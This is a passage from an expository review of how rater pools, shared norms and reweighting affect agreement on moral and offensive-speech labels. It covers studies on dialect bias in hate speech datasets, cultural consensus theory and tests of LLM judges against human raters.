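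*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) recommends labeling skin tone with at least two raters from each of at least five regions, for a total of at least ten per image instead of the usual three. It also suggests recruiting raters from the region where developers will use a system, if they know it. Both suggestions seem sensible for moral labels, though nobody has tested the exact numbers on such labels.

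Two raters per group are enough to estimate agreement over a whole dataset if many different people take part, but far too few to show that groups disagree about a particular comment. When alpha is about 0.15, noise typically makes up 85% of the variance in a single rating. With that much noise, a researcher needs about 14 raters from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation between them on one comment. For a gap of half a standard deviation, the number is about 54 per group.

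Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's figure of 20 raters is the total per comment, not per group. They found that more raters added little and some variability remained however many they used. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool, 20 raters will include only two of its members on average.

Assigning raters to items at random can leave many items with no rater from a small group. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool and each item gets three raters, about 73% of items would have no rater from the minority. With 15 raters per item, about 21% would still have none. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for telling careless ratings apart from real disagreement between groups, needed more ratings per item to recover the minority's opinion when the minority was smaller.

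*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about group averages. It also warns that language-model labels, which could fill the gaps cheaply, may be systematically wrong for certain groups. A dataset maker can avoid the shortage more directly by reserving rater slots for each group on every item.

Reserving places for particular groups is only useful if the platform's records are accurate. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* recruited people by the ethnicity listed on Prolific and then asked them again. Many answers differed from the records, especially among people listed as Latino, who often described themselves as white. Putting people in the wrong groups makes the groups look more alike than they are, and tends to push GAI towards 1.

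### Reweighting to a target population

A dataset maker who can't recruit a balanced pool can give some ratings more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the ratings of under-represented groups until the proportions match those of the target population, and training a model on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a pool has eight secular raters and two churchgoers, but the target population is half secular and half churchgoing. The dataset's maker copies each churchgoer's rating so that it counts four times. If two of the secular raters and both churchgoers call a joke offensive, the original share is 4 out of 10. After copying, it is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, and the majority label changes from not offensive to offensive.

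Eckman and colleagues tested the method in simulations of offensive language and hate speech. Training on an unrepresentative pool hardly affected a model's accuracy but harmed its calibration, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the population would apply the label. Copying ratings corrected this. For example, a poorly calibrated model might rightly predict that most people would accept a joke but put the share who would object at 10% when it is 40%, and a moderator who relied only on the majority label would not notice the error.

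Reweighting makes the results less precise. In the example, the ten raters provide about as much information as 6.4 equally weighted ones, and if one of the two churchgoers has eccentric views, those views count four times as much as a non-churchgoer's. Reweighting also cannot add a group that is absent from the pool, or make the churchgoers on a platform resemble churchgoers elsewhere.

Anyone who uses this method should also calculate alpha before making the copies. A rating always agrees perfectly with its own copy, so alpha for the enlarged dataset would be too high.

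### Which figures a dataset should report

A single alpha for the whole pool isn't enough to distinguish between most of the situations described above. The figures in this table would be enough, and a dataset maker can calculate nearly all of them from ratings a diverse project already has.

| Figure | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of people in each group, and ratings per item from each | Shows which comparisons rest on a handful of raters |
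| Share of ratings with each label, by group | Reveals differences in strictness and labels that are rare |
| Percent agreement and alpha, with a confidence interval | Describes consistency in the pool as a whole |
| Alpha within each large group, and xRR and normalised xRR between groups | Separates noisy ratings from consistent differences between groups |
| The same figures for each type of item | Exposes disputes that an overall average hides |
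| Alpha before and after the removal of raters | Shows how much of the agreement came from filtering |
| Agreement of raters with themselves on repeated items | Separates carelessness from a stable minority view |

The groups should be those most likely to differ on the label. For jokes about religion, that means asking raters about their religion. Raters seem willing to answer, since more than 95% of Pei and Jurgens' participants filled in the demographic questionnaire.

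*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) cites repeated calls for dataset makers to release every individual rating instead of only the majority label. With those ratings and the raters' backgrounds, other researchers could calculate most of the table themselves, including for groups the makers did not consider. Detailed profiles can make a rater identifiable, so makers may have to merge small categories or restrict access to the data.

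A maker with a narrow pool and little money can still have a second pool label a random sample of the items. Wong and colleagues suggest using a trusted group, such as subject experts or experienced raters, and comparing both the IRRs and the xRR. They suspect collusion or overly simple guidelines if the original raters agree with one another much more than the trusted raters do. For moral labels, the second pool could instead come from the part of the target population missing from the first pool. Having five new raters label each of 300 comments would take 1,500 ratings.

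## When high agreement reflects a subculture's norms

Agreement between raters is evidence for a label because several people are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently, the probability is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, that all five are right and 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, that all five are wrong. Five matching answers are therefore right with probability 0.328 ÷ (0.328 + 0.0003), or 0.999. If the five instead repeat one judgment they all learned from the same church, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's answer, and the probability that they are right is only 0.80.

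Raters judge independently only if one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Even raters who have never met can fail this condition because they grew up with the same norm.

Few pools are at either extreme, but even a small amount of shared opinion makes agreement much weaker evidence that a label is correct. In the last column of the table, raters follow a shared norm on one question in ten. The norm is right 80% of the time, and nobody knows which questions the raters use it to answer.

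| Raters who all agree | Probability that they are right, if independent | Probability that they are right, with the shared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.82 |

When raters may be using a shared norm, unanimity among twenty people is weaker evidence that a label is correct than unanimity among five. If a fifth of independent raters would get each question wrong, twenty of them would all be right only about 1% of the time, so twenty people who agree have probably used the norm. On an easy question, twenty independent raters would often agree too.

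### What a community thinks, what harms a group and what is wrong

A moral label can be right by at least three standards. It can correctly record what a named community thinks, whether something harms a particular group, or whether it is wrong in general. If five churchgoers all call a joke about Hindu gods acceptable, their label could be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

| What the label is meant to record | What the churchgoers' agreement shows |
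|---|---|
| Whether their church finds the joke acceptable | A good deal, if they are typical members |
| Whether the joke hurts Hindus | Little, unless they know how Hindus react to such jokes |
| Whether the joke is acceptable in general | Little more than one churchgoer's opinion would, if all five relied on the same teaching |

If a label is meant to capture a church's norms, the members' shared teaching is part of what the dataset maker wants to measure, and the raters only have to be a fair sample of the members. Such local agreement is enough for some purposes. The moderator of a church's own forum wants to know what its members will object to, and ratings from outsiders would make the labels worse. A support forum for gay teenagers might want to allow reclaimed words that a nationally representative pool would flag. Broadening the pool would then impose the majority's norms on those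 teenagers.

But belonging to a community doesn't guarantee agreement. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests how language models behave in culturally specific conversations, recruited at least five raters with national or ethnic ties to each of 12 cultures to judge conversations tailored to their own culture. Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.359 among the American raters and 0.132 among the Indian ones. There may be no single right answer to "what Indians think" on such questions, and five Indians are a small sample of a large and varied country.

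Whether a joke hurts Hindus is partly a factual question about Hindus. Churchgoers could answer it well if they had Hindu friends or had studied the subject, but their agreement with one another doesn't show that they have.

Philosophers disagree about whether any moral standard exists beyond what people think. If none does, "wrong in general" can only mean something like "wrong in the eyes of most people", and five members of one church are a poor sample of most people. If such a standard exists, the churchgoers' agreement is evidence about it only to the extent that they formed their views independently. Either way, agreement among five people with the same upbringing gives a dataset maker only weak evidence that an act is wrong in general.

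The same labels often serve several purposes. A developer may use labels that were good evidence of one community's views to train a classifier for everyone. The alpha doesn't change, but it supports a much weaker claim when the labels are used this way.

### Telling raters about a tweet's dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran an experiment on what raters do when they learn something about a tweet's author. They took 1,351 tweets from two hate speech datasets and had MTurk workers say whether each was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Five workers in each of three conditions rated every tweet, and each condition had its own workers:

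- In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet.
- In the dialect condition, 143 workers also saw which dialect of English a computer model thought the tweet was in.
- In the race condition, 81 workers saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect.

The table gives the answers for tweets in African American English.

| | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe |
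|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

Workers who learned the author's likely race were about 30% less likely than the control group to say that a tweet could offend someone. Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the workers themselves.

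Overall, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time about offence to anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. About three quarters of the workers in each condition were white. Someone who saw only the control group's labels would have had no reason to suspect that the labels depended on missing information. More workers of the same kind would have produced the same labels, because they would have lacked that information too.

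Workers rated the same tweets with different information, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than surveys that compare raters of different politics or religion. But besides a fact about the author, the instructions for the dialect and race conditions included an explanation that certain expressions are harmless when Black people use them. The race condition also included worked examples, one of which marked a tweet with a reclaimed slur as not toxic. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks. Some workers may have learned something about the dialect, while others may have just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers. An experiment that named the dialect without explaining which words were harmless would help separate these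 explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show which labels were right. Taken literally, "offensive to anyone" covers any tweet that would upset a single person, so the control group's labels may have been more accurate. If the label is meant to record whether a tweet offends its intended readers, the workers who knew the dialect probably did better. A panel of African American English speakers could have tested this directly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text, which is a fair summary as long as it isn't read as attributing the whole problem to annotation.

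Agreement between datasets can also reflect a shared error. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and the classifiers from all five tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates in tweets in African American English than in tweets in Standard American English. If the raters behind all five datasets misread the same expressions, the five together are little better evidence than one that the dialect is more abusive. The choice of tweets could be another common cause. The tweets in one of the datasets were found by searching for terms on a list of hate speech, and such a search will pick up many harmless tweets if the list includes words that speakers of a dialect use innocently.

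### A second pool and the people targeted

xRR measures agreement between two pools that label the same items. It can expose a norm shared by the first pool, but only if the second pool's members lack that norm. If five churchgoers share one judgment that is right 80% of the time, a sixth churchgoer who agrees adds no information. An outsider who is also right 80% of the time, for separate reasons, raises the probability that the judgment is right from 0.80 to 0.94 by agreeing and lowers it to 0.50 by disagreeing. One well-chosen outsider can therefore provide more information than a hundred extra members of the original pool. Disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong, though, since the outsider may have misunderstood the item.

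When a label is about harm to a group, members of that group are the obvious outsiders to ask. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that they are usually well placed to judge because they are affected by the harm and probably know the most about it. A majority vote can easily hide their view if they are a small part of the pool.

Fleisig and colleagues built a system to find comments that the targeted group might rate differently from the majority of raters. One model predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts how a particular person would rate the comment on a five-level scale, based on a description of that person's demographics and online experiences. Together, they estimate how the targeted group would rate the comment, so a moderator can review it when the estimate differs from the majority label.

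The researchers trained the second model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings. Adding the descriptions reduced its average error from 0.88 points to 0.69 when predicting individual ratings, and from 0.76 to 0.59 when predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group.

Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from demographic groups in the same dataset, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions fitted more than one rater, so a full description nearly identifies a person. Most of those people probably also had other ratings in the training data, so the model may have learned about individuals as much as about groups. Single traits helped little. The error was 0.88 with race alone, the same as with no information about the rater, and 1.0 with gender or politics alone. Extra information shouldn't make a model worse, so the training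 was probably somewhat unstable, and small differences between these figures mean little.

The system can only suggest comments to check. It named exactly the right target groups for 58 of 100 comments, and at least some of them for 81. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as uniform or replacing its real members with predictions. They also note that people in a persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves safely, in which case nobody can collect their ratings.

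Being the target of a comment doesn't always make someone a good judge of it either. Some comments in the data target racists, and few dataset makers would let racists decide whether criticism of racism is harmful. The argument for deferring to targets works best for groups attacked for who they are. Even then, it concerns harm to that group, and the targets' judgments alone don't settle whether a comment is wrong in general or breaks a platform's rules.

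### Guessing how others would answer

A cheaper test is to ask the existing raters how another group would answer. If the churchgoers all call a joke about Hinduism acceptable but predict that Hindus would object, the label may not apply outside the church. The test depends on raters knowing how other people think.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, measured how well Americans can predict what other political groups find offensive. They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, of which 600 mentioned guns and 600 mentioned abortion. In a pilot, 66% of the MTurk workers were Democrats, so the researchers reserved places for at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents among the 20 raters of each comment. Raters said how offensive they found a comment and how offensive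 they thought each of the other two groups would find it.

The table compares majority labels using Cohen's kappa. Each row concerns two groups' guesses about a third.

| Comments and guesses | Agreement between the two sets of guesses | Agreement of each with the third group's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| General, what offends Republicans | 0.49 | 0.37 (Democrats' guesses), 0.35 (Independents') |
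| General, what offends Democrats | 0.44 | 0.38 (Republicans'), 0.46 (Independents') |
| General, what offends Independents | 0.37 | 0.37 (Republicans'), 0.43 (Democrats') |
| Abortion, what offends Democrats | 0.57 | −0.05 (Republicans'), 0.00 (Independents') |

When Democrats and Independents guessed which general comments would offend Republicans, they agreed with each other more than either group agreed with actual Republicans. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that inter-rater agreement can be misleading, because a pool of these two groups would label what offends Republicans fairly consistently but inaccurately. The gap is moderate, and it doesn't appear in guesses about what offends Democrats or Independents.

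The abortion result is far more striking but harder to trust. Republicans and Independents reached 0.57, the highest agreement in the study between any two groups of people, while their guesses matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance. But Democrats' own answers also showed almost no agreement with Republicans' own answers (0.05), Independents' (0.03) or automated classifiers' (0.06). Democrats may have had a distinctive view that everyone else misjudged, or their majority labels may have been mostly noise, which no guess could have matched. Alpha among the Democrats on these comments would help distinguish these explanations. On comments about guns, kappa was close to zero for nearly every pair, even pairs that agreed reasonably well on general comments, which looks more like a problem with the labels than a political dispute.

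It is still useful to ask raters to guess how another group would respond, because a predicted objection gives the dataset maker a reason to ask that group directly. A prediction that everyone will agree is weak evidence, since raters who share a norm may also share a stereotype of the other group.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask villagers about local customs without knowing the answers themselves. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder proposed a way to estimate both the answers and how well each person knows them. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that everyone draws on one set of answers, and that people who don't know an answer guess independently. For yes-or-no questions, an analyst can proceed as follows:

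1. For each pair of people, find the share of questions on which they gave the same answer, double it and subtract 1. This corrects for lucky guesses.
2. Estimate each person's "competence", the share of answers they know. If the assumptions hold, the corrected figure for a pair is the product of their two competences. People with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 would have a corrected figure of 0.40, which means that they match on 70% of questions.
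3. Check that one set of answers is enough to explain the whole pattern of agreement.
4. Combine the answers into an "answer key", giving more weight to more competent people.

The third step uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying pattern explains. The usual rule of thumb is that the group shares one culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody has a negative competence score.

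This criterion is easy to pass. In the earlier example, churchgoers' and secular raters' scores correlate at 0.60 within each group and 0.40 between them. Because the data are scores, the analyst can calculate eigenvalues from these correlations. Ten churchgoers give eigenvalues of 6 and 0, so they pass. Five churchgoers and five secular raters give 5 and 1, so they also pass as a single culture, even though a third of the agreement within each group comes from norms that the other group lacks. For two equal groups, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is (within + between) ÷ (within − between), which falls below 3 only if agreement between the groups is less than half of agreement within them.

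With eight secular raters and two churchgoers, the eigenvalues are about 5.4 and 0.6, a ratio of 9. The analyst would estimate a competence of 0.77 for the secular raters and 0.58 for the churchgoers. "Competence" here means knowledge of the answers most people in the pool share, so the method would give the churchgoers' ratings less weight even though they know their own norms well.

The answer key is likewise specific to a culture, as Romney, Weller and Batchelder intended. If everyone in a village believes that night air causes fever, the key for "Does night air cause fever?" is yes. That is the right answer for an anthropologist recording the village's beliefs, but not for a doctor. For moral labels, the method suits a dataset maker who wants to know what a named community thinks, but it doesn't make that community's consensus evidence that an act harms outsiders or is wrong in general.

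### Evidence of agreement across groups

People with different backgrounds often agree, and a dataset maker who assumed otherwise would waste money on second rater pools. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans what they would do about hate speech if they ran a social media platform. Each person read four descriptions of a series of posts. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack, the poster's party and job, and the severity of the language.

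Overall, people chose to remove 60.4% of posts attacking Black people, 58.6% of those attacking Jews, 54.8% of those attacking Palestinians and 54.6% of those attacking white people. Republicans and Democrats were both more willing to act against posts attacking Black people and Jews than against those attacking white people. Both were also more likely to act against more severe language, and neither was harder on posts by its opponents. Only Democrats were more willing to act against posts attacking Palestinians than against those attacking white people.

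Democratic participants overestimated how often Republicans would act against posts about white people and underestimated how often they would act against posts about Black people. Republican participants greatly underestimated how often Democrats would act against posts about Jews. These errors are another reason not to rely on raters' guesses about other groups.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed mainly over how much to remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, and the gap reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. This is mostly a difference in severity, but it can change many labels when opinion is nearly evenly split. If 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would remove a post, a panel of five Democrats would vote to remove it 73% of the time and a panel of five Republicans 46% of the time.

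The study also left out a large part of a rater's job. Participants read that a post contained, for example, dehumanising language about a particular group, but raters have to decide for themselves whether a joke is dehumanising or merely critical, and whom it is about. Americans could agree that racist posts are worse than rude ones and still disagree about which posts are racist. Sap and colleagues' experiment on dialect suggests that shared norms matter a good deal when raters make that judgment.

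People who agree on a description may still disagree about what follows from it. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed people false headlines. Republicans who accepted that a headline was false were still half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. A mixed pool might therefore agree that a post is false but split over whether it is "unacceptable". Misinformation is a different subject from hate speech, but both studies found that Democrats wanted more removed.

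*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) reports a cross-country check of ETHICS, a dataset that developers use to test whether language models understand basic moral values. Ten English-speaking MTurk workers in India relabelled each short example in the everyday-morality part of the test set, and their majority vote matched the American label 93.9% of the time. If half of the examples describe wrongdoing, that is a kappa of about 0.88, far higher than for most judgments of offence. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than moral disagreement.

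This is good evidence that the American labels in ETHICS reflect more than American norms. But ETHICS is meant to cover shared values, so its examples are presumably less divisive than the average online comment. Indians who speak English and work on an American platform also probably know American norms better than most Indians do. And the majority vote could hide a lot of disagreement among the Indian workers.

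*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) also reports broad agreement. Its 612 raters considered values, rights and duties that might bear on 100 situations, and on average they agreed with 81% of these considerations. Agreement rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but groups with equal rates may still have rejected different items. Raters also said 30% of the time that a perspective was missing. People who agree that honesty and kindness both matter in a situation may still disagree about which should take priority, and labeling an action "wrong" or "acceptable" requires making that choice.

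The evidence for agreement is strongest for broad priorities and clear cases. Raters from one background are probably adequate for labeling an unprovoked assault as wrong. Their agreement is more suspect when a comment is ambiguous, uses another group's dialect or concerns a group that none of them belongs to.

### Models checked against the same raters

Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its output with human labels that they set aside before training. If those labels come from the same pool as the training labels, the classifier can score well by copying the pool's mistakes.

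Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on one of their two hate speech datasets. Its accuracy against the human labels was 94.3% on tweets in African American English and 87.5% on tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Accuracy alone would have misled a developer about how well the classifier handled African American English. Among tweets that the raters had judged inoffensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of the others. The classifier had exaggerated a pattern in its training labels, but this reduced its accuracy only slightly because raters had marked more than three quarters of all tweets in the dataset as offensive.

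Those error rates are still calculated as if the human labels were correct. If raters wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did the same, the developer would count the classifier's answer as correct. Comparing the classifier's answers with the same raters' labels could not reveal that kind of mistake.

The problem also affects "LLM judges", language models that replace human raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding when such a replacement is justified. An analyst repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, swaps one for the model's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap raises agreement, or if it increases disagreement by no more than 10% after allowing for chance.

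The test measures whether a model preserves what the raters have in common, including any shared norm, so it can mislead. For example, two of the churchgoers correlate at 0.60, of which 0.40 comes from the intended value of a joke and 0.20 from their shared reactions. Suppose one model follows the intended value and another follows the churchgoers' norm, each with random noise of variance 0.2. If correlation is used in place of alpha, a panel needs an average correlation of at least 0.56 to pass.

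| Model follows | Correlation with one churchgoer | Average for two churchgoers and the model | Result | Correlation with the intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended value | 0.52 | 0.54 | Fails | 0.82 |
| The churchgoers' norm | 0.67 | 0.65 | Passes | 0.71 |

The worse model passes where the better one fails. Adding the worse model would also raise agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, which the dataset maker might take as proof that the model judges jokes better than people do.

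Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They describe a bias shared by people and the model as a limitation of every test based on human ratings. When they simulated such a bias, models noisier than the human raters still passed less than 5% of the time. So the test can detect noise even when people and the model share a bias, but this doesn't show that it can detect the bias.

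The researchers tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With their standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and raised agreement in 49 of those 71. The best evidence that passing is meaningful comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But what a photograph shows doesn't depend on who labels it, and moral datasets have no known correct labels to check against.

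On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. It may have judged the cases more consistently than the human raters did, or it may have learned the norms most common among people like them. On a sample of 300 chatbot conversations from DICES, ten of the eleven models lowered agreement below the initial 0.20. This doesn't prove that those models judge safety badly, because the DICES raters disagreed so much that a model could differ from the pool overall and still match one group within it.

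A second model is not necessarily an independent check. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict which comments would offend members of each party, and its predictions agreed more with the majority vote of nine automated classifiers than with people. But models don't share all their errors. Agreement among the nine classifiers, most of which were trained on different datasets, was only 0.22 to 0.27 on comments from the three news channels. Two models are more likely to provide separate evidence if they were trained on different people's judgments, but developers often can't find out whose judgments a commercial model was trained on.

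For datasets that record raters' backgrounds, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group and requiring the model to pass in all of them. This would catch a model that matches only the majority, but it requires at least three people from each group to rate every item, and few moral datasets have that many raters per group.

Even with enough raters, a model may look worse for some groups because their ratings are noisier. Treating the kappas in *CuBEs* as the reliability of one rater gives a reliability of about 0.74 for the average of five American ratings and about 0.43 for the average of five Indian ratings. A model that predicted each culture's norms perfectly would then correlate at 0.86 with the American averages but only 0.66 with the Indian ones. A developer who set the same pass mark for both could reject a model that predicts Indian norms as well as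 American ones.
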